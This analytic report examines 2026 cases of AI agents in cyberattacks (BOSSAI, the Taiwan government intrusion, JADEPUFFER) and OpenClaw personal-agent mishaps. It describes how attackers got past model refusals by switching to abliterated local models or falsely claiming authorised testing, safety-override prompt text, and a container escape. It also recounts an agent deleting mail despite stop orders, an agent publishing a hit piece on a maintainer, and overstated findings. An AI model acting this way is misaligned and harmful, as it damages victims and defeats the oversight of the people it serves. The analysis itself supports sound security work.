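The hacker barely used Claude Code. The ten entries in its history, from three sessions, are checks of which model was running, tests of the connection and one request to install software. Stories correctly list Claude among the campaign's tools, but there is no record of its use in the attacks.

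DeepSeek was an open-weight model, but the hacker's agent used it through DeepSeek's own service instead of running it locally, so the company could have stopped the agent. The hacker routed Claude Code and Codex traffic through a third party to make it harder to trace, but connected directly to DeepSeek. Unit 42 believes the hacker chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. If so, the attack depended on what DeepSeek tolerated as a provider, not on its published weights.

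### Was the margin narrow?

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow". It argues that the targets' settings stopped the attacks, so the agent would have succeeded against targets with weaker ones.

The agent might have found an exploitable system if it had kept going for a few more hours. It looked at only about 100 of the 25,209 n8n systems that FOFA listed in China. If 3 percent of the listed systems, or about 750, had a form that was open to anyone, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The agent's sample may not have been random, and many systems in it didn't answer, so its failure is even weaker evidence that no exploitable systems existed.

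But the session is equally consistent with there being no exploitable systems. The agent found three systems with old software, none of which met the attack's other conditions. A login requirement is an ordinary defence, so the targets weren't necessarily lucky that one stopped the attack. "Narrow" would be a fair description if the agent had found an open system and then failed because of a typing error.

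Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes" also seems too strong. A FOFA search for n8n returns the list of systems immediately, and a short script can check the versions of 40 machines. The agent saved the hacker the trouble of reading about flaws and deciding what to try next. That is useful, but it is unlikely to amount to hundreds of hours of work for a sample of this size.

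Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and the report recommends several of its products, including an AI security assessment. This is a reason for caution about Unit 42's interpretation of the results, but less of a reason to doubt the results themselves, because a company trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to invent an agent that failed. Piazza was also more modest about the campaign in an interview with IT Brew. "Overall, they weren't very successful," he said, adding that the same was true of most AI attacks his team was seeing.

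### BOSSAI

The agents in the second case did gain access to target systems. *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, 2026 by the backup and security software company Acronis, describes a system that one operator in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis' researchers found the operator's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations.

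BOSSAI had 12 agents, nine of them active. Some built and maintained the servers, while others looked for weaknesses, carried out attacks or wrote reports. They used open-source platforms made for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. The operator ran the system on both their own graphics processors and rented machines, according to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026).

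BOSSAI's agents didn't communicate with each other, although Acronis calls them a "mesh" of agents working together. The operator read one agent's report and pasted it into another agent to continue the attack. In this respect, BOSSAI was less autonomous than SecFlow, whose workers shared files, or knaithe's agent, which moved between stages by itself. Within a single task, however, BOSSAI's agents had a lot of freedom, because the operator had told them not to ask questions.

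At first, the operator used commercial models to help build the infrastructure and write code. According to Acronis, these models resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several required proof that the work was legal and declined to continue when the operator didn't provide it. Chinese models with published weights also refused, and responded with lectures about cyber law.

The operator then turned to abliterated models running locally. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacking agents ran almost entirely on these models. The attacks are therefore a confirmed open-weight case, though the operation as a whole was mixed because it used commercial models for some of the supporting work.

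### What the operator lost by going local

Acronis found that the local models were less effective than the commercial ones and lacked computing resources. Some agents reported weaknesses that didn't exist, and others treated a failed test as a discovery. According to Lagonsin, more than half of the serious findings from one testing tool were false. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, for example, a tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw in the web server. The agents also produced more text than one person could read, so the operator had to spend time sorting real findings from false ones.

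This case can't establish that removing a model's refusals makes it worse at hacking. The operator's hardware probably limited them to fairly small models, which make more mistakes whether or not someone has altered them. Some of the errors may also have come from the testing tools, since conventional scanners raise false alarms too. A fair test would give the same attack to a hosted model, but the hosted models had refused to take part.

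The comparison with knaithe has similar problems. DeepSeek's service let knaithe use a large model without special hardware, and the log of that session contains no invented flaws. But the log covers only one session, while Acronis had the records of nine active agents, which gave it many more chances to find a mistake.

One agent came across a Honduran military system while working on a search related to Mexico, judged it out of scope and dropped it. In its summary, Acronis calls the target a military base, while Lagonsin calls it a military host, meaning a computer on a network. Neither reports that the agent had broken in.

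In penetration testing, the scope is the list of systems that the client has allowed the tester to attack. BOSSAI's agents used platforms made for this kind of work, so it isn't surprising that one of them, given a search about Mexico, treated a Honduran system as out of scope. A person with the operator's aims would probably have noted the system and come back to it later.

The operator had left this choice to the agent, and it happened to limit the harm. The reason the agent gave was the boundaries of its task, not a moral objection to attacking a military, and the operator had removed the safety training that would normally lead to a refusal. Acronis blames the operator's instructions, which told the agent not to ask questions and so left it to settle doubtful cases alone. Acronis also warns that unsupervised agents can drift beyond their task. In this case, drift might have led the agent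 to attack the Honduran system without anyone having decided that it should.

### Which breaches did the agents achieve?

The operator pointed the agents at "hundreds of organisations in eleven countries". The agents collected data or gained access at about ten of them, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in, according to *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026). In at least eight of the countries, the agents had only scanned or queued targets.

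The success rate is a few percent at most if calculated as ten out of hundreds, but about 40 percent if only the 25 or so organisations that the agents seriously attacked are counted. The second figure is a better measure of how the agents did when they tried to get in, but it overstates their success because the ten include cases where there was nothing to break into.

The main results were as follows:

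| Target | What the agents did | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei's dispatch system for fire and ambulance calls | Requested records through its data interface | Case records from seven districts |
| A Taipei fire department's patient platform | Found that it required no login | Patient data from 2018 was open to view |
| A supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Logged in with a default administrator password | Access to at least 18 database tables |
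| A Taiwanese lender | SQL injection | Data from an account table |
| Three Thai universities | SQL injection | Student data and a table of 2,563 administrator records |
| Two more Thai universities | Found places where SQL injection worked | No confirmed theft |
| Households in Mexico | Combined official data and copied a phone directory | About 330,000 records, with no reported break-in |

In SQL injection, an attacker sends text to a website, and the site's database runs it as a command. It is one of the oldest ways to attack a website, and standard tools have automated it for years. BOSSAI's agents had access to such tools. None of the successes in the table required a new technique, and a patient hacker without AI could have achieved each of them.

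The dispatch records are the most serious confirmed theft. They contained the time and type of each emergency, the status of the case and the location down to the street, but couldn't be used to track ambulances live. The patient platform held more sensitive material, including heart readings and video from inside ambulances. Acronis's summary says that the operator's breaches led to the theft of medical data, but The Hacker News notes that the detailed account of this platform says only that the data was exposed. Exposure is the safer claim, because an agent can find an unprotected page without copying its contents.

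The agents also failed against several emergency services. They tried to guess logins for the national fire agency's portal and scanned the fire departments of five cities, but Acronis confirmed no break-in at any of these. The default password had worked at the dispatch supplier, but the agents then tried and failed to take control of the server.

The agents appear to have carried out the break-ins and copied the data themselves. Acronis had the agents' conversations, and The Hacker News attributes these actions to the agents throughout. It is less clear who chose the targets. The Hacker News writes that the agents selected 489 possible targets at 45 Thai institutions, whereas Lagonsin writes that the operator found the universities with search tools and picked the most promising. Both the agents and the operator may have played a part, since the operator carried every result from one agent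 to the next.

BOSSAI's agents weren't necessarily better at hacking than knaithe's. They ran for longer, and many of their targets had weaknesses that could be exploited without special conditions, such as default passwords the owners had forgotten to change. Knaithe's n8n attack worked only on systems with an old version of n8n and an open form. If knaithe's agent had looked for default passwords, it might well have got into at least one system too.

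### The arrests in Taiwan

Less than two weeks after Acronis published its report, Taiwanese authorities announced arrests in what appears to be the same case. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three hackers of running an automated attack system named BOSSAI through servers abroad. The Bureau believes they attacked national and local fire services from April onwards to find information about patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital. They allegedly sold this information to funeral businesses, which could then approach the families before competitors did.

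詹's *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (2026) reports that the investigation began after an undertaker and a bereaved family argued in September and the police came. Investigators then asked how the undertaker had learned of deaths so quickly. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意* (2026) adds that they found the suspects by comparing unusual connections in the fire services' systems with records of internet use. A court ordered two of the three suspected hackers detained, and the third was released on bail.

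The police account supports Acronis's because it draws on separate evidence, from the victims' systems rather than the attacker's server. Both accounts mention the name BOSSAI, the fire services and Hualien, where Acronis placed the operator and the authorities searched a suspect's home. The police also give a motive. Acronis could only presume that the operator wanted money, and it even mentioned espionage in its introduction.

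However, the two accounts differ on how many people were involved and which systems were breached. Acronis is highly confident that a single person ran BOSSAI, while the authorities suspect three hackers. Both could be right if one of the three operated the agents and the others helped in ways that left no trace on the server. The authorities also say that the hackers entered systems belonging to the national fire agency and the fire department in Taoyuan, a city near Taipei. Acronis had found only failed or unconfirmed attempts against the national agency's portal. Acronis observed the operation for 12 days, and the alleged attacks went on for months, so its list of breaches may well be incomplete.

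Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't prove that the three suspects took part in BOSSAI's foreign operations. The case is still under investigation, and no court has convicted anyone.

It is also unclear how much of the harm to the families came from the agents. According to 報新聞, the undertaker had bought radio equipment set to the fire service's private channel and used it to listen to ambulance crews. He could have learned of some deaths this way without any hacking. The basic scheme was not new either. In September 2025, the broadcaster that carried 詹's report reported on a hacker who had broken into the emergency call system in Kaohsiung, another Taiwanese city, and worked with funeral businesses.

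### Hosted and local models in attacks

The BOSSAI case is stronger evidence than the knaithe case that open weights contributed to an attack. When providers' models refused, the BOSSAI operator continued with local models that no provider could cut off. In the knaithe case, a provider could have intervened throughout, and there is no report that it did.

The two cases also show that hosting alone doesn't determine whether a model will help with an attack. DeepSeek's hosted model carried out knaithe's attack, while other Chinese models refused requests from BOSSAI's operator. The difference could come from the models or from how the attackers phrased their requests. knaithe's agent received written procedures and a technical task, which may have looked more like ordinary security work.

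Acronis writes that the refusals "forced" its operator to use local models, but lying to the commercial models may have been easier. They had asked for proof of legal authority, and the operator didn't provide any. Acronis says it isn't clear what would have happened if the operator had forged a letter from a client. CrowdStrike and Talos found that other attackers got past similar objections merely by claiming to have permission. If this operator had done the same, a closed model might have carried out the attacks, perhaps with fewer mistakes.

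Acronis ends its summary with a warning about the "massive potential harm" from unmonitored local models. Like Unit 42, it has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious, and its results are more modest than the warning. But it describes the agents' failures at length, which makes its account of their successes easier to believe. Its researchers told Lagonsin that AI doesn't necessarily make an attacker more sophisticated but can give one person much greater reach. The breaches fit that description, since one operator was able to try old methods on many organisations at once.

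The local models' weakness is the part of this result most likely to change. An operator with more rented computing power can run a larger open-weight model, and each new release makes the models that fit on modest hardware more capable. But one person would still have to read everything the agents produced, which is the other problem Acronis describes.

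## Which "open-source AI" attacks cannot be tied to an open-weight model?

Researchers could name the models in the knaithe and BOSSAI cases because both attackers had left their files exposed. Nobody has publicly identified the model in three other 2026 cases that also come up in arguments against open models: an intrusion into Taiwan's government, an extortion campaign by an operator called JADEPUFFER, and an agent that the security company Symantec captured with a decoy server.

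### The Taiwan government intrusion

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had spent four days in early July breaking into the systems of an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers ran up to eight agents at once across 12 waves. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

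The agents broke in by guessing passwords based on employee ID numbers and by finding test pages that let anyone in. None of the break-ins needed a previously unknown flaw. Of the 85 accounts, 84 also gave access to other internal systems, because the government's shared login required no further proof of identity. The agents also looked for new flaws in sample code for that login, but Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that nothing they found there led to a confirmed break-in.

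The agents checked their own work better than those in SecFlow or BOSSAI. They rated each finding by the evidence for it and discarded seven false alarms, including a suspected SQL injection that was really a mail server timeout.

Some stories exaggerate how far the attack spread. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* lists the nuclear safety agency among the places the attack "hit". But Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, described the agents scanning the agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, not breaking into them.

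### How frameworks became models

Dream named two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, either of which can run on a closed model.

CyberScoop's story nevertheless opens with hackers using "open-source artificial intelligence models", although it later correctly calls Hermes and OpenClaw frameworks. TechRadar calls the eight agents "eight open-source AI models" and describes the attack as "fully open source" in its headline. But eight agents can share one model, because each agent is a separate loop with its own context. SecureWorld's otherwise careful account also refers to "open-source models and harnesses" (harness is another word for framework).

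Dream's publicity is easy to misread as saying that the attackers used an open-weight model. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Dream's claim that the attackers combined public AI models with open-source agent software. Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, added that "every component of it is publicly available". But closed models are also publicly available in this sense, since anyone can open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. The framework's name, Hermes, can also mislead readers because its developer, Nous Research, publishes open-weight models under the same name.

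Dream could not determine which model the attackers used (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). *Farming The Mainframe* (2026), from the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, cites Dream's post and also lists the model as unknown, explaining that Dream recovered "the structure surrounding the model".

The 1,395 files didn't reveal the model, most likely because the archive held the agents' reports and results but not the frameworks' settings. In knaithe's case, Unit 42 had both the settings and the session logs.

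The other clues fit open and closed models equally well. According to SecureWorld, the models at first refused to carry out attack steps, until the operators described the work as an authorised penetration test. The models therefore probably weren't abliterated. But both commercial models and unaltered Chinese open-weight models had refused requests from BOSSAI's operator, so a refusal doesn't show whether a model is open or closed.

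The attackers' internal notes were in Simplified Chinese, which suggests a Chinese-speaking operator but is weak evidence of which model was used, since Chinese-speaking attackers have used both Claude and DeepSeek. Tenable lists DeepSeek, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw as tools that gave knaithe, JADEPUFFER and the Taiwan operator similar abilities, but there is evidence of DeepSeek use only in knaithe's case.

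### What Taiwan confirmed

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on August 13 that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. The ministry described an attack from overseas that combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The ministry said the affected agencies had dealt with the incident, and it did not mention China.

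This is good evidence that the attack happened, but it doesn't confirm all of Dream's account. The ministry's statement, as the news agencies report it, doesn't repeat Dream's figures, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. *資通安全網路月報* (2026), a monthly security bulletin from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, names both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent and mentions SQL injection among the weaknesses that attackers exploited. Dream's agents had dismissed their suspected SQL injection as a false alarm, so the ministry may be describing more than one attack.

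The ministry's mention of manual work is also hard to reconcile with the headlines about a "fully autonomous" attack. Dream itself used the phrase "near-autonomous" and wrote that building such a system "takes more work than 'just' running a model". The operator had to adjust the system to its task, coordinate the agents and refine how they chose between routes of attack. Dream calls some of this "fine-tuning of decision logic". In machine learning, fine-tuning usually means retraining a model, which is easiest with open weights, but Dream seems to mean changing the rules around the model, since its examples are the scoring system, the loops for correcting mistakes and the research sessions between waves.

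A person set the harmful aim, so this is human-directed misuse, though the agents made many of the choices. Tenable says the agents decided when to move on to new sectors, which would include the moves to the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. It also treats that sequence of targets as a sign of Chinese intelligence priorities, but the sequence is much weaker evidence of them if the agents picked the targets themselves.

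It is also unclear who overcame the agents' refusals. Tenable writes that the agents talked themselves past their safeguards, while CyberScoop and SecureWorld say the attackers persuaded them. The second account is more plausible because human attackers often falsely claim to have permission. The difference matters for safety because an agent that invented an authorisation on its own would be more worrying than one that believed its operator.

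### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave the name JADEPUFFER to an operator whose agent ran what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. The agent got in through Langflow, the application builder that knaithe's agent also tried (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). It searched the Langflow machine for passwords and keys, then logged in to its real target, a production database server, as the administrator. Sysdig doesn't know where the agent got the administrator's credentials, so the operator may have supplied them.

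The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries on the server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data was already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

According to Clark, paying the ransom would not have helped the victim, because the agent's code printed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it. The agent clearly received the output of its other commands, so a copy of the key may survive in its logs. But a criminal who wants to be paid has good reason to store the key properly, so losing it looks like a malfunction within a case of human-directed misuse, unless the operator didn't care whether victims got their data back.

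Sysdig saw only the commands arriving at the machines, so it had to infer that a model was acting. The commands came with comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. This suggests that a model wrote the code, but a person could have copied it from a chatbot.

The timing makes it less likely that a person was carrying out the attack with a chatbot's help. The agent created an administrator account and failed to log in with it. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that fixed the probable cause, and the next login worked. It made other fixes like this during a session of more than 600 distinct commands. A person with a chatbot might make one such fix in half a minute, but would struggle to keep up that pace.

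The most convincing evidence is that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary sentences planted on the target and acted on them, whereas a fixed script would have ignored them. Clark doesn't say what the sentences were or how the agent responded, perhaps to avoid helping attackers spot the trap, so outsiders can't check this evidence.

Clark also counts the Bitcoin address in the ransom note as evidence, but it is ambiguous. Bitcoin's documentation uses the same address as an example, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't tell whether the operator controls that wallet.

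This evidence concerns whether a model was acting, but doesn't identify the model. Clark names no model and had no access to the agent's settings or standing instructions. The agent searched for keys it could steal to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, but those targets don't show which model it was running on. Langflow is open source, but it was the software the attacker broke into, not the agent's model.

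After Sysdig published these findings, the operator returned to the same Langflow machine with a program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) connects the two attacks through the contact address in their ransom notes. ENCFORGE is conventional ransomware that contains no language model, and the agent's job was to get it running. It encrypts about 180 types of file, including the formats people use to store open-weight models on their own computers. Sysdig estimates that replacing a company's custom-trained model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

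The agent failed to download ENCFORGE. It then spent about five minutes writing a series of scripts to get out of the container, a sealed-off part of the machine, and run the program on the machine itself. Clark describes the escape as working but gives no count of encrypted files, and it isn't clear that ENCFORGE ever ran. The agent had requested "lockd", but Sysdig found the program on the attackers' server as ".lockd", with a dot in front.

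The Langflow machine may also have been a decoy, since Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured files. In that case the second attack was a near miss, although Sysdig describes the database server in the first attack as belonging to a real victim. The evidence from the second attack doesn't identify the model either.

### The agent in Symantec's decoy

In the Symantec case, there may be no single model to identify, because the agent was designed to run on other people's model servers. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers captured the agent's full instructions in the summer of 2026. An agent framework has to send its instructions and tool list to a model, so a fake model server can collect both without attacking anyone.

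The instructions listed about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling hijacked machines. They let the agent take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. That was a limit, not a count of actions taken, because the decoy didn't run the tools. Symantec therefore has strong evidence of what the operators intended, but the capture doesn't show how well the agent worked or whether it harmed anyone. The decoy also recorded more than 127,000 requests, but these came from tens of thousands of addresses, so they can't all be attributed to this agent.

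The agent looked for self-hosted models and for gateways, which pass requests on to one or more models. Symantec also describes operators using stolen keys to commercial services. The same agent could therefore use either an open-weight model on a stranger's computer or a closed model on a company's account. The operators evidently expected to use commercial models at least some of the time, because the agent's instructions included text meant to override those models' safety controls by presenting password theft as ordinary software development.

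They would also have had plenty of open-weight models to choose from. A scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys, published in January 2026, found about 84,000 exposed Ollama machines that advertised tool calling. The scan ran for months, so presumably fewer were online at any one time. The count includes every machine attackers could have used, whether or not they did.

The CyberWire, a security news service, reports that Sysdig caught an attacker using an exposed Ollama server as the "brain" of an attack tool that was still in development. The model was probably open-weight, because people use Ollama to run open-weight models on their own machines.

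Openness affects how this kind of theft can be noticed and stopped. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but on an exposed home machine only the owner can notice the theft, and the only sign may be a slow computer. The owner can prevent it by keeping Ollama's default setting.

### What would identify the model

Investigators can identify a model from records that the attacker or the provider keeps. Each type of record has a weakness:

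| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| A settings file | The model the operator chose and the address that received the requests | Whether the agent used that model during the attack |
| A log of the model's replies | The model name attached to each reply | Whether a relay supplied a different model under that name |
| An access key | The service that issued it, and possibly the account | Which of the service's models the agent used, or whether the key was stolen |
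| A provider's records | The account, the model and the requests | Anything about a model that ran locally |

Several records are much more convincing than one. SecFlow's settings, for example, listed five model options, so they couldn't show which model was used in a particular attack. A log with matching times would have narrowed the options, and the provider could then have confirmed which model it was.

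Asking the model to identify itself is less reliable than any of these. Some open-weight models call themselves ChatGPT or Claude because their training text included conversations with those systems.

The heavily commented code in the JADEPUFFER case was useful evidence that a model wrote it rather than a person, but it didn't show which model. Many models write code that way because they learned from much of the same material and sometimes from each other's output. An agent's instructions also affect its style, so one model can write very differently in two frameworks. Software can sometimes tell models apart by their text when it has samples from every candidate, but an investigator with a few attack scripts doesn't know which models are candidates. An altered open-weight model might not match any of the samples.

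An agent's mistakes don't identify its model either. BOSSAI's local models reported weaknesses that didn't exist, but such errors aren't limited to weaker open-weight models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the same problem in Claude, a closed model, which often overstated its findings during the attacks and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

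Anthropic could name the model in that campaign because it was Anthropic's own. Providers are among the best sources, but they don't all publish what they know. According to Lee, the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products, and a model run locally has no provider to report it. Attacks that used open-weight models are therefore more likely to end up in the "unknown" category than attacks that used Claude or ChatGPT. This is a reason not to assume that the models in these three cases were closed, though it doesn't show that any of them was open-weight.

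The Taiwan case may be the easiest to resolve. Dream still has the archive, and a provider that hosted the model may have kept requests from early July that mention the same government systems. Sysdig has only the commands it received, so identifying JADEPUFFER's model would probably require a provider's records or access to the operator's machine.

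## What went wrong with personal agents in early 2026?

The attackers in the cases so far meant to do harm, but in January and February 2026, people who had given agents harmless jobs, such as sorting mail or compiling a news digest, began to have trouble too. The best-known of these cases all involved OpenClaw, the open-source framework that also appeared in the Taiwan intrusion. None of them is confirmed to have used an open-weight model.

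### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. The project had several earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, and took its current name at the end of January 2026. The software runs in the background on the user's computer, often a Mac mini, and the user sends it messages through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The United Nations University (UNU) describes it reading files, browsing the web, sending emails and running commands while its owner sleeps. People also use it to manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

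A model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw keeps notes in text files. *Memory* (2026), part of the project's documentation from January, describes a daily log and an optional file, MEMORY.md, for whatever is worth keeping longer. At the start of a session, the agent reads the log for that day and the day before. The agent can rewrite another file, SOUL.md, which describes its personality.

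At each timed wake-up, the framework prompts the model to follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and not to revive tasks from earlier chats. According to OpenClaw, the model decides what to do if the file doesn't exist.

OpenClaw spread unusually quickly. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, the first code dates from November 25, 2025, and by February 15 the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub.

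OpenClaw users choose which model runs their agent. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* gives the default in early 2026 as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. Many users had a reason to change it, because an agent resends its context to the model at every step, so the bill grows fast. Dataconomy lists MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.30 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In February, M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 were the two most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*. OpenClaw leads OpenRouter's ranking of apps that share their usage data.

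So open-weight models probably ran a good share of OpenClaw agents, but that doesn't show which model was involved in any particular incident. The February figures cover all OpenRouter use, with or without OpenClaw, and leave out users who paid a model developer directly or ran a model at home.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on keeping advanced AI doing what people want. She let OpenClaw manage a small test inbox for weeks, where TechBriefly reports that it did well, and then connected it to her real inbox.

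According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the OpenClaw agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when the director asked it to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent read so much mail from the inbox that its context filled up. This triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, this happens by default and without notifying the user. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model sees only the summary and the most recent messages.

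Yue's request was presumably among the older messages by then, because the agent had read so much mail since. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Willison quotes. The agent still had the job of clearing out old mail, but without the condition she had attached.

The agent then began deleting emails. Willison describes a screenshot of the chat that shows the agent's commands and its notes on them. One note was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", except for a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

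TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent tried to delete them. The loss may not have been permanent, since the agent's commands targeted Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

### Why this was not defiance

The evidence fits a malfunction better than it fits an agent that read Yue's instructions and carried on anyway, which is what several stories imply when they report that the agent "ignored" them.

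If Yue's explanation is right, the instruction to wait was no longer in the model's context when the deletions began. The deletions also served the job she had given it. The agent was still sorting mail by age and sparing what was on its list, which would be strange if it had taken up some other goal. It also posted its commands openly in the chat Yue was reading, so she could object within a minute.

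The stop messages are harder to explain, because they arrived after compaction and so can't have been removed by it. They may have reached the framework without reaching the model straight away. According to OpenClaw's page on the timer, a wake-up has to wait if the queue for the agent's main session is busy, and Yue's messages may have waited in the same way while the agent finished its turn. The screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows more commands and no answer to her, as one would expect if the model hadn't seen the messages yet. If a log showed that "STOP OPENCLAW" was in the context when the model issued its next command, the incident would be reclassified as self-directed misbehaviour, because the model would have carried on after reading a stop order.

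The agent's apology doesn't settle whether it knew the rule when it deleted Yue's emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue wrote to the agent afterwards that it had deleted her emails without approval, and it answered, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." Yue had just told the agent what it had done wrong, and models readily apologise when a user accuses them. The agent could also have looked up the original instruction on disk before replying.

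Yue is the only source for the compaction explanation, and part of it may come from what the agent told her. But it fits how the software works, and TechBriefly reports that other users had complained on GitHub about losing days of context to silent compaction. It also explains why weeks of testing didn't reveal the fault. The test inbox was too small to fill the context, so it couldn't have triggered compaction.

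No one has named the model, and a closed provider would almost certainly have served the request too. The choice of model could still affect how often this kind of accident happens. An agent whose model has a small context window has to compact its history sooner, and by default the same model writes the summary. Someone running a small model at home would therefore be at greater risk than someone using a large hosted one.

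After the incident, the agent wrote a new rule into its memory that it must get explicit approval before any bulk operation on email. The memory files are a better place for this rule than the chat because compaction doesn't touch them, but the rule only works if the agent reads and follows it.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

A few weeks earlier, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw while snowed in. It sent him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

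Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly". The model is unknown, but a loop in the framework, in which each message sets off another, could have produced hundreds of texts with almost any model. A model that misread what it was supposed to do with its new access could have done the same. Either would be a malfunction. There is no sign that the messages served any purpose of the agent's own, although the headline's "goes rogue" suggests an agent with a plan.

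### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been swamping projects like his with poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required a human who understood the code to take part in every new contribution, as he explains in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

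On February 10 an account called MJ Rathbun, whose website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The maintainers had set that task aside for beginners, so one of them, Shambaugh, closed the pull request. About 30 to 40 minutes later, according to Longterm Wiki's timeline, the agent published a blog post about him. The agent had gone through his past contributions and personal website, and it accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity. It linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and later apologised there.

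In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The maintainers later decided that the agent's proposed speed-up was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously after about a week, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had set up MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog often and manage its own reminders. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied only that it should act more professional.

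One line of the operator's account, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the rest. It stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, a file that OpenClaw agents read at startup. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and the instructions in it were to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It contained nothing about attacking people. Its "only real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole", which the agent broke by most people's standards. The model presumably had this rule in its context, along with several others that encouraged the opposite.

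### Did it act on its own?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

The last of these is easy to doubt. Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that stretch. The agent also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have.

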